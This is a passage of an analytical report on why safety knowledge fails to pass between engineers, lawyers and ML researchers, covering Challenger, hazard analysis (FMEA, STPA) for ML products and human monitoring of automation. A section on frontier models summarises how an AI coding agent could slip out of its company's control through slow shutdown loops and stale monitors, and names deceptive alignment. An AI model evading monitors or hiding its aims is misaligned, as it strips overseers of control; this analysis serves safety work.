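# Why safety-critical knowledge fails to cross between engineering, law and machine learning

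## How safety knowledge gets stuck between engineers, lawyers and machine learning researchers

Safety-critical knowledge is knowledge of how a system can harm people and what prevents it. It includes facts about hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions, and methods for finding and controlling them. Engineers gain it from tests and accidents, lawyers from litigation, and machine learning (ML) researchers from experiments. ML researchers build software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The people who most need a piece of safety-critical knowledge often work in a different profession from the people who have it. Sociologists and management scholars have studied since the 1970s why such knowledge stays within the group that produced it. The most relevant works draw on disaster inquiries, spaceflight, product development and a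 zoology museum.

### Three communities and their evidence

Engineers who work on safety write two main kinds of document. A hazard log is a running list of the hazards in one system, with each hazard's causes, severity and control measure, and the person who has to close the entry. A standard is a set of requirements that an industry has agreed on, often after accidents. Logs usually stay inside the company. Anyone can buy a standard, but it tends to come years after the incidents that prompted it, and it seldom describes them. Both are used in system safety engineering, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisation, and designs hazards out or controls them. Engineers earn credit for systems that work, pass certification and arrive on time, but designing out a hazard early produces little visible evidence of their work.

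For a lawyer, evidence is whatever a court will admit, and how much is enough depends on the burden of proof, which sets which side must prove its claim and how firmly. In most civil cases in England and the United States, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts publish judgments, and a higher court's judgment binds the courts below it as precedent. A mistaken view of a technology can therefore last in law until somebody with the money and motive challenges it. Settlements often include confidentiality terms, so what the parties learned about a product may never reach the public record. Lawyers do well by winning or avoiding cases for a client, and sometimes it is best for the client if they keep what they know private.

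Machine learning researchers settle many of their arguments with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model and compare the result with earlier ones. They publish conference papers and post drafts online, sometimes within weeks of an experiment. This makes them faster and in some ways more open than engineers or lawyers, although the large AI companies keep much of their work to themselves. Reviewers favour a new method or a higher score, and a careful account of one hazard in one company's product has no obvious place to be published. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not, has largely adopted the same habits.

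Even within a single profession, a safety warning can fail because it doesn't meet the accepted standard of evidence. On the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. They feared that cold would weaken the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster segments. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that the advice carried little weight because NASA accepted hunches and observation in its laboratories but required quantitative analysis for a launch recommendation. The engineers had chosen 53°F because the coldest earlier launch, at that temperature, had the worst O-ring damage, but their own charts also showed problems on the warmest launch, at 75°F. Managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe to fly. Vaughan wrote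 in her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that this reversed the normal demand for proof that it was safe, which a lawyer would call shifting the burden of proof. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

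### Four barriers

Knowledge can fail to cross between communities for different reasons, which call for different remedies. To compare the cases that follow, this report uses a new working classification of four barriers, listed below. The categories overlap.

People face an access barrier when they never see the knowledge they need because it is secret, unpublished or in a literature they do not read. Suppose a maker of hospital infusion pumps finds that the pumps' display freezes when the battery runs low, and records this in an internal hazard log. A second company buys the same display for a ventilator, but its engineers cannot read the log.

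A meaning barrier arises when people see the knowledge but understand its terms differently from those who produced it. An ML team might report that its pedestrian detector is "robust", meaning that accuracy falls only slightly on a set of altered test images. A transport official might take the word as a promise that the detector will work in fog, snow and every other untested condition.

A fit barrier occurs when people understand the knowledge, but applying it in their setting would not work or would require them to give up too much. For example, a factory might require two inspectors to examine and sign every change to a machine, which is sensible at ten changes a year. A software company that retrains its model every night could adopt this rule only if it gave up nightly retraining or let its inspectors sign without looking.

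The last barrier is incentive. People could use the knowledge, but acting on it would leave them worse off or is nobody's job. For example, a contractor who services lifts notices that one make of door sensor fails in damp buildings. Telling the manufacturer would take a day of unpaid work and might annoy the client who chose the sensor. No one has asked him to report such faults, so he just replaces the sensors.

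The nearest published scheme is by the management scholar Paul Carlile. His *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) distinguished three boundaries between specialised groups, and illustrated them with a collaborative engineering tool from the early design of a vehicle. *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, a restatement later that year, used the example of a price. At a syntactic boundary, both sides share a language that is good enough for the task. Everybody understands what the price covers, so one side can transfer what it knows. At a semantic boundary, something new has made the old word unclear, and the parties have to work out what "price" means now, which Carlile calls translation. At a pragmatic boundary, their interests conflict as well, so they have to negotiate trade-offs and transform knowledge they have built up over years, and some of them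 will lose by it. They still need shared meanings and a shared language to do this. According to Carlile, the characteristic mistake is to treat a pragmatic boundary as if transferring knowledge were enough.

Carlile's example is the market for passenger jet engines. In the 1990s General Electric began to sell engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them, so it redesigned the engines and gave maintenance workers a say in the design. Its rival Pratt and Whitney recognised that servicing mattered and bought service companies, but did not change its engines or its organisation. It made money servicing General Electric's engines and mostly lost money servicing its own. Carlile chose this single commercial case to fit his framework, so it illustrates the mistake but is not evidence of how common it is. Still, it shows that a community can receive and understand a piece of knowledge and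 not act on it.

The meaning barrier corresponds closely to Carlile's semantic boundary. The access barrier mostly comes before any of his boundaries, because he wrote about groups inside firms, which can usually get each other's documents, whereas an engineer cannot read another company's hazard log or a sealed court file. Access overlaps with his syntactic boundary only when the obstacle is unfamiliar notation or jargon. The fit and incentive barriers split his pragmatic boundary, where, as Ariadne's *Limits to Information Transfer* puts it more plainly, one community's hard-won knowledge may negatively affect others. They are separate because they need different remedies. If a method does not work in the new setting, someone has to redesign it. If it works but people would rather not use it, redesigning it is wasted effort, and a legal duty or a payment may do more.

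### Scattered warnings and structural secrecy

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters and found common features: institutions with rigid beliefs, "decoy" phenomena that drew attention away from the real danger, and complaints from outsiders that the institutions neglected. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) described long incubation periods in which people ignored or misread signals of danger. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of lecture slides from the Brazilian university UNESP, reproduces the accompanying definition of a disaster as an event with major unintended consequences that follows from the collapse of precautions a culture had accepted as adequate. The slides add that knowledge of risks is unevenly spread through society, and raise the question of who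 is surprised when a disaster comes. Usually some people are not surprised, such as Turner's neglected complainants, who had relevant knowledge but lacked the standing to make an institution use it.

Turner explained disasters partly by what institutions believed. Vaughan, who worked through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents on Challenger, added an explanation that doesn't depend on closed minds or a cover-up. She defined structural secrecy as the way "organization structure concealed the seriousness of the problems" from people responsible for technical oversight. Everyone knew that O-rings were coming back damaged, as Vaughan (2004) pointed out in *Theorizing disaster*, but the structure hid how much the damage mattered. NASA reviewed each launch in four tiers. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the material had shrunk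 to two pages and ten minutes, without the ambiguities and contradictory data, so the person at the top could miss the danger even if every summary was honest. Safety staff depended on the project's own engineers for information, and an outside safety panel inspected only occasionally.

The teleconference before the launch had the same defect on a smaller scale. Its 34 participants were at three sites and could not see people at the other two. Thiokol's team in Utah went offline to confer, and four managers there reversed the recommendation against launching. When NASA's managers asked whether anyone had more to say, the engineers in Utah said nothing, so people at the other sites did not know they still objected. The engineers did not know that, during the break, the senior decision-maker at NASA's Marshall centre had been making a list of people to call to stop the launch.

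Vaughan also found that NASA and the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, led by former attorney general William Rogers, understood the same words differently. Commissioners were angry to learn that a NASA manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception. The Commission also reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Vaughan found the memo, in which Ray had written that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and had listed changes that would make it acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, read the phrase "acceptable risk" in the booster charts as a sign that NASA was playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found that the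 phrase was routine language from an official procedure and also appeared in the charts for other shuttle components.

Vaughan's correction is convincing about what the words meant, but it does less to weaken Feynman's underlying complaint that NASA kept flying because the previous flight had ended safely. She herself reports that each successful mission strengthened the belief that the damage was harmless.

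### Cooperation without agreement

Professions that differ this much over words and evidence can still work together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) explains how, using the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the museum. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data on evolution and the environment, and he relied on amateur collectors, hired field hands and university administrators who had other purposes. They cooperated without a consensus, partly because Grinnell set exact methods for collecting and describing specimens. They also shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. The paper lists four types: repositories,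 such as a specimen collection; ideal types, such as a simplified diagram; territories with a shared outline that each group fills in differently; and standardised forms.

A hazard log or a benchmark could plausibly serve as a boundary object between engineers, lawyers and ML researchers. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star later complained that readers had focused on the flexibility of boundary objects and neglected the working arrangements around them, and she denied that the concept is useful at every scale. A document that lets people cooperate without agreeing also lets them carry on without noticing that they disagree. This is mostly convenient in a museum, but it can be dangerous when people are deciding whether a machine is safe.

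### When non-transfer is a failure

When knowledge doesn't spread to a new setting, that is a failure only if the knowledge would have helped there. Showing that it would have helped takes separate evidence, such as a trial in that setting, success somewhere comparable, or a fall in harm after people finally adopted it. The software company that turned down the factory's two-signature rule may have been right, since communities sometimes reject a method because they know their own work well.

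Hindsight also makes this judgement harder. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people told how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely and changed their view of which facts had been relevant, whether or not what they were told was true. He took the idea for his experiments partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which, as he recalls in *Hindsight bias*, showed how people blamed commanders for missing signals "buried in noise".

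Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. A meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski (1991) found an overall correlation of only 0.17 and estimated that hindsight might change the decisions of 0 to 27% of people, depending on the task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three replications of Fischhoff's study, of which two failed and one, with 890 participants, succeeded.

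A better reason for caution is that investigators search the files for warnings when they already know what broke. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the O-ring problem. The memo seemed prophetic after the Challenger accident, but the word could not have singled out the fatal part beforehand. "Catastrophe" was an official NASA category for the effects of a part's failure, and Vaughan found that more than 700 shuttle parts shared the boosters' classification. The signals from the O-rings were also confusing at the time. Flights without damage followed flights with damage, the worst case came after a run of cold nights that engineers thought unlikely to recur, and by mid-1985 erosion was so regular that they took it as proof that they understood the joint. Turner's method has a related limit, because studying disasters does not reveal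 how many organisations receive scattered warnings and come to no harm. Vaughan still considers the Challenger accident preventable, because the problem had been visible for so long.

### The questions for each case

For each case, we ask who knew what and when, what stopped the knowledge from reaching another field, what finally carried it over, and how long that took. The cases include hazard analysis in machine learning, human supervision of automation, robot law, the four-fifths rule in fairness software, the Post Office Horizon convictions, the General Motors ignition switch, sycophancy research and safety cases.

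The interval begins when one community demonstrably has the knowledge and ends when people in the other community change what they do, which can be long after they first hear of it. If they have not yet changed anything, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum. Because hindsight can distort these dates, they should rest as far as possible on documents that people wrote before the outcome was known. For the same reason, a warning counts for more if it stood out from others at the time.

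## Hazard analysis and machine learning developers

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a design could hurt people, ideally done before anyone is hurt. Two methods dominate discussion of hazard analysis for AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system can fail and rank the failures. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for control actions that are unsafe even when no part has failed. Engineers have used both methods in spaceflight and nuclear power, and anyone can buy or download a manual, but most companies that build ML products use neither.

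An invented example shows what the methods involve. A clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about drug doses. The chatbot uses a language model (an ML system that generates text), which reads a copy of the clinic's prescription records before it answers.

### Scoring failures with FMEA

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) divides FMEA into seven steps. The analysts first list the chatbot's functions, one of which is to state the right dose for the person who will take the drug. They then write down how that function could fail, for instance by stating an adult dose when a parent asks about a child. In the third step, they describe the effect, an overdose, and score its severity as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10.

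Next the analysts identify the cause, which is that the parent did not mention an age and the chatbot did not ask. They expect this to be uncommon, so they score occurrence at 3. In the fifth step they list the controls that might catch the failure and score detection, where 10 means hardest to detect. The only control is a pharmacist who reads a few transcripts each week, so they choose 7. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, 9 × 3 × 7 = 189. Finally they recommend actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers. If the chatbot had to ask for the patient's age before giving any dose, occurrence might fall to 1 and the risk priority number to 63.

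| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an adult dose for a child | Overdose | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Replies in English to a patient who wrote in Polish | Patient has to phone the clinic | 4 | 7 | 7 | 196 |
| Gives no answer because the records are offline | Patient has to phone the clinic; staff get an alarm | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

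The wrong-language failure scores higher than the overdose, which is absurd. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and it is unclear what the product of the scores measures. The product is also unstable. If the analysts had chosen 2 or 4 for the overdose's occurrence, its product would have been 126 or 252. A sensible team would deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10 whatever its product, and would value the list of failures more than the arithmetic.

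### Looking for unsafe control with STPA

STPA comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, who argues that nobody can establish a system's safety by examining its parts separately. She attributes accidents to inadequate control by operators, managers and regulators as well as machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents as her first lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a chatbot may crash often without hurting anyone, or may never crash but give the same dangerous answer every time.

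The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people affected cannot accept. At the clinic, a patient might be injured, die or go without treatment. Then they define the hazards, assuming worst-case conditions in the environment. One hazard is that a patient has a dose instruction that differs from what the doctor now wants. The analysts invert this hazard to get a safety constraint: no patient may have an instruction that conflicts with the doctor's current decision.

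The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The doctor controls the treatment by changing prescriptions. The chatbot instructs the patient, who decides what to take. The doctor gets feedback from blood tests and reports of symptoms. The pharmacist can switch the chatbot off, but learns of problems only from the transcripts.

In the third step, the analysts check each control action against the four kinds of unsafe control action, which Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) list in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. For the action "tell the patient to take a dose", they might write:

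- Not providing it creates a hazard. The chatbot refuses to discuss insulin, and a diabetic patient skips an injection.
- Providing it creates a hazard. The chatbot tells a patient to take a dose that the doctor has since halved.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The chatbot tells a patient to take a painkiller before asking when they last took one.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long. The chatbot guides a patient through a ten-day reduction of a steroid and stops on day four.

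Finally, the analysts work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the halved dose, a doctor halves a patient's blood thinner at 10 a.m. after a blood test, but the chatbot's copy of the records only updates overnight. At 3 p.m. the patient asks how much to take that evening, and the chatbot gives the old dose. Nothing has broken, because the doctor recorded the change, the overnight update is on schedule, and the model read its copy correctly. According to Leveson, accidents often happen this way, when a controller's picture of a process no longer matches the process. The clinic could let the chatbot read the live records, or stop it from giving doses based on a copy more than a few minutes old.

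An accuracy score would not reveal this hazard. If the developers marked 2,000 test answers against the records the model had read, they would count the 3 p.m. answer as correct, so the chatbot could score 100% and still be dangerous. An FMEA might also miss the problem, since the overnight update worked as intended, although a careful analyst could list "record out of date" as a failure mode.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common measure of model performance) describes a real case with the same structure. An American healthcare model chose patients for extra care by using their healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, and more accurate cost predictions would not have helped. The model's developers had worried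 about bias but had not seen that their choice of stand-in concealed it.

### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

A US National Academies committee found in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that the ML and safety engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures" and must reconcile them. ML researchers do not generally write formal specifications, model whole systems or carry out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). According to the National Academies' research agenda, they mostly evaluate a model by itself, usually only for accuracy on its task. Safety standards require components that engineers can interpret and trace, which ML researchers are still learning to build. The committee studied physical systems such as vehicles and medical robots, and did not focus on chatbots.

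The committee illustrated the gap by comparing error rates. The best computer vision algorithm misclassified 3.0% of images on ImageNet, a standard object recognition benchmark, which is 30 million times the one-in-a-billion error rate that a safety-critical system commonly has to meet.

Engineers traditionally close such gaps with redundancy. Suppose a car has six detectors, each of which misses 3% of pedestrians, and the system fails only when all six miss the same person. If their errors were independent, the chance of a joint miss would be 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion, which meets the target. With five detectors, the chance would be about 24 in a billion, which is too high.

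The detectors' errors are not independent, because fog and poor light affect every camera at once and detectors trained on similar data have the same gaps. The National Academies describe both sources of error. If one scene in 10,000 is foggy enough to make all the detectors fail, the joint error rate is at least one in 10,000 however many detectors the car carries, which is still 100,000 times the target. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure probabilities in this way gives organisations a false sense of control. Radar and laser sensors help more than a seventh camera would, because they tend to fail for different reasons than cameras do.

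The two numbers are also in different units. ImageNet accuracy counts errors per image, while engineers often state safety targets per hour of operation. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours for a lorry on a motorway. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, and at a 3% error rate it would misread 3,240 of them. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the next image would correct them or the object would be irrelevant. But successive images look alike, so some errors would last long enough for the vehicle to act on them. Converting one unit into the other requires knowing how errors cluster and how the vehicle responds, which a benchmark score does not measure. The committee gave no unit for its one in a billion, and took its 97.0% from a 2019 paper. Its comparison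 is good evidence that the two communities count different things, but it does not measure how much better an ML component would have to be.

### First trials with ML practitioners

Hazard analysis did reach ML in industries already used to dangerous machines. Qi and colleagues found 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems, mostly in autonomous vehicles, ships, drones and robots. Only two covered the development process as well as operation, although a fault in an ML model often originates in its data or training.

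The methods were much less familiar in companies that make ordinary software. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of ML. They were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes.

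The participants strongly agreed that such processes would give useful structure to their work, which was often improvised. They were less hopeful that their employers would adopt them. Researchers got credit for papers and product teams for launches, so anyone who proposed a slow analysis was asking colleagues to act against their own interests. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. STPA also starts from a map of the system, and one research scientist said it was very difficult to get ML teams to write one down. Several participants wondered how either method could work for a language model with no defined application.

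These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, most of whom worked for large multinationals. They already worked on social and ethical risks, so they were probably more sympathetic to the methods than the average developer. Their testimony helps identify obstacles to using the methods but provides little evidence of whether the methods work.

In *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), the same group tried the methods on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and using the product to make a film storyboard. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

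| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both methods revealed a problem that the group had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and the model would then serve artists from those groups badly. Only STPA exposed faults in how teams dealt with each other. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late to be of use, and testing the finished model would not show why the filter was missing.

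The counts don't measure quality, because nobody checked how many of the problems occurred in a real product. The analysts were also outsiders to the systems they studied, and none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. But they showed that someone could produce a plausible list of hazards in about a day and a half without knowing the model's internals.

### Handing the work to language models

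Three years after the interviews, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) reported in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that ML practitioners still seldom adopted FMEA or STPA because of the time and paperwork involved, developers' lack of safety training and little support from managers.

Hong and colleagues proposed using a language model for the tedious part of hazard analysis. They deliberately chose a harmless product, a chatbot that recommends walking trails, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to work through a modified STPA. From 20 stakeholders they derived 145 losses, and from those 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than $2. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50. The list included the possibility that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions, which they said they would not otherwise have anticipated.

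The experiment shows that generating a list of hazards now takes very little effort, but choosing between them still takes work. The researchers designed controls for three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did not design controls for the hazard that could send a walker into a storm. Convenient examples were reasonable for a demonstration, but a busy product team with 50 hazards and no safety engineer could easily make the same choice for worse reasons. Hong and colleagues warn that developers without training may do a more superficial analysis.

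The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up the writing of an FMEA but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. Because the risk priority number multiplies all three scores, small inconsistencies can reorder the whole list of failure modes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools for automated STPA sometimes cite safety standards that do not exist, or write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

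The solution was to divide the work between ordinary software and a language model. The software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. Automatic checks then flag vague wording and unverified standards, and the tool will not email or print a report that fails them unless an engineer gives a written reason. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots prevent the model from skipping a combination, but the software cannot add a controller that the model left out of the control structure, such as the pharmacist in the clinic. A person who knows the workplace therefore still has to check the diagram.

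### Hazard analysis of frontier models

By 2026, researchers were applying hazard analysis methods to the most capable AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The company was generic, reconstructed from documents published by AI developers. The paper defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The analysis used STPA and two related methods instead of FMEA, because FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components.

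The STPA identified a scenario in which the safety team orders an agent to be shut down, but the order arrives after the agent has done the damage. The team may have recognised the danger and then lost time on approvals, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Every control exists and works, but the company still loses control because the loop is too slow. The researchers noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring that reviewed an agent's sessions after they had ended, by which time a colleague might already have accepted the code.

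A second method, which looks for gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system, showed that the published safety frameworks named someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to cut it back. Companies may well have such a person without saying so. With the third method, which traces how ordinary variations in work combine, Carlucci and colleagues found that a company might upgrade its model overnight and leave its monitors calibrated to the old one. They also found that human reviewers tend to read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and so confirm what the agent intended instead of judging what it did.

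STPA needed little adaptation for the analysis, which is evidence that frontier AI is not too strange for it. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they declined to rank them. Other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. Their third method also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, which would not hold if an agent were deliberately evading its monitors, the most important case for alignment researchers.

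FMEA has been more awkward to adapt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contains a sample entry in which the component is a model's alignment training and the failure mode is deceptive alignment, meaning that the model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The entry rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. It describes the worry clearly but gives a team little to work with, because there is no record of past failures from which to estimate occurrence, and a deceptive model would pass the tests normally used as a control. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a broader "AI-FMEA" that also covers data, software tools, unclear escalation paths and people's tendency to trust automation. This adds much of what critics say FMEA leaves out, but makes the list of failure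 modes far longer.

### Do the methods fit?

In 2022, Dobbe criticised work on "AI safety" for concentrating on the mathematics inside a model and neglecting how people used it. In predictive policing, for example, a model forecasts crime from police data. Researchers can adjust the model to satisfy a fairness metric, but officers who already over-police some neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next model. Dobbe proposed widening the boundary of the analysis to include the police.

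Kroll and colleagues make the same complaint four years later and reject the assumption that AI is too novel for existing safety science. They argue that benchmarks for "safety" and "alignment" measure properties of a component, and they use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why that is not enough. Boeing defended a new subsystem in the plane by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, the company did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed. By the same reasoning, a language model's good record in customer service is weak evidence that it is safe in a clinic.

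Part of the quarrel comes from a meaning barrier, because the two sides use "safety" in different senses. The National Academies committee used it to mean protection from physical harm to people, property and the environment. A developer who reports a "safety" score usually means that a model refused harmful requests or gave acceptable answers on a test. In a heading of the later *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe writes that AI safety "is misunderstood as model reliability". Still, some AI researchers had paid attention to the older discipline. Hong and colleagues cite a 2022 hazard analysis framework for code-writing language models, by Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues.

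The best reply on behalf of ML is that hazard analysis assumes a specification, and learned systems do not have one in the usual sense. An engineer can compare a valve with a document that defines what it should do. An ML component's specification is its set of training examples, and the National Academies committee accepts that this set will always be incomplete. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly argues that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a network trained by trial and error. Rismani and colleagues could not find a satisfactory way to break a text-to-image model into parts for either method.

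General-purpose models add a second difficulty. Traditional safety engineering begins by defining an operating domain, such as motorways in daylight, and then analyses the hazards within it. Dietterich, who favours bringing ML into safety engineering, concedes that general-purpose AI has no such domain except in narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology also change the range of possible harms. Dobbe largely agrees on these facts but concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

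The disagreement shrinks once analysts specify which system they are analysing. A language model that anyone can use for anything has no operating domain, and no hazard analysis of the model alone could be close to complete. The clinic's chatbot and a coding agent within one company each have a domain, a known group of users and a short list of intolerable outcomes, even though they may use the same model. The objection about specifications is also weaker against STPA than against FMEA, because analysts can treat the model as a controller that might issue any instruction and put the safeguards around it. Analysing a capable model that deliberately works against those safeguards remains an unsolved problem.

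Kroll and colleagues reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from how real systems cause harm. This position is unlikely to persuade alignment researchers. It is also unnecessary, since Carlucci and colleagues applied the same tradition to loss of control and got useful results.

### What kept the methods out

Access to hazard analysis methods was a minor obstacle. Leveson and John Thomas published the STPA handbook in 2018, and many of the people interviewed in 2022 already knew something like FMEA. The methods did fit general-purpose models poorly, but that cannot explain why so few teams analysed ordinary products with a defined use. Incentives explain more in those cases, because hazard analysis takes time that managers would rather spend on a launch, and often nobody has the job of doing it. Language models make an analysis less work to draft, but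 they don't give anyone a reason to act on it.

Qi and colleagues report that engineers had applied STPA to autonomous vehicles by 2017. In 2025, Hong and colleagues found that adoption was still rare elsewhere, so the delay has lasted at least eight years and continues.

It is harder to show that the delay has caused any harm. Rismani and colleagues say that safety engineering significantly reduced accidents in aerospace and medical devices, but they also note that new regulations and organisational changes accompanied its adoption in fields such as medical devices and cars. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of regulatory review. None of the ML studies compared products whose developers had done a hazard analysis with those whose developers had not. A company could begin to fill this gap by doing an STPA before a release, sealing the list of hazards,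 and comparing it a year later with the incidents users reported.

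## Human supervisors of automated systems, from cockpits to self-driving cars and AI law

The clinic's chatbot had one human safeguard, a pharmacist who read a few transcripts each week and could switch it off. Designers of automated systems often rely on a person like this to watch the machine and step in when it fails. By the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, had shown that people do this job badly. Most of their research was on industrial plants and cockpits. Developers of self-driving cars and lawmakers writing rules for AI have since relied on the same kind of supervisor.

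### Why people monitor reliable machines badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over in an emergency. Bainbridge gave several reasons why an operator would do both poorly.

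The first is attention. Vigilance experiments since 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Suppose an operator checks a gauge every ten seconds through an eight-hour shift, and the automation fails once in 20 shifts. The operator makes 57,600 checks for each failure, and because almost all of them find nothing wrong, checking comes to seem like a waste of time.

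Taking over from automation is also difficult. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost them, and an emergency usually demands more skill than normal running. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds has no time to do this. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the fault became too large.

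Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She recommended alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the system.

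Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how much people's monitoring suffers. In their first experiment, 24 volunteers who were not pilots used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel and watched a set of engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most of the gauge malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others. The volunteers with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions the system missed, while those with changing reliability caught about 82%.

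In a second experiment, other volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. This suggests that people in the first experiment could see the failures but had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. It also gives some support to designers who think that a supervisor with nothing else to do will cope. But even the more reliable automation missed about two malfunctions every ten minutes, while a supervisor on the road may go for months without seeing a dangerous failure. The experiment therefore cannot show how well that supervisor would watch.

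*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the later research and separates two related problems. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's advice. It leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

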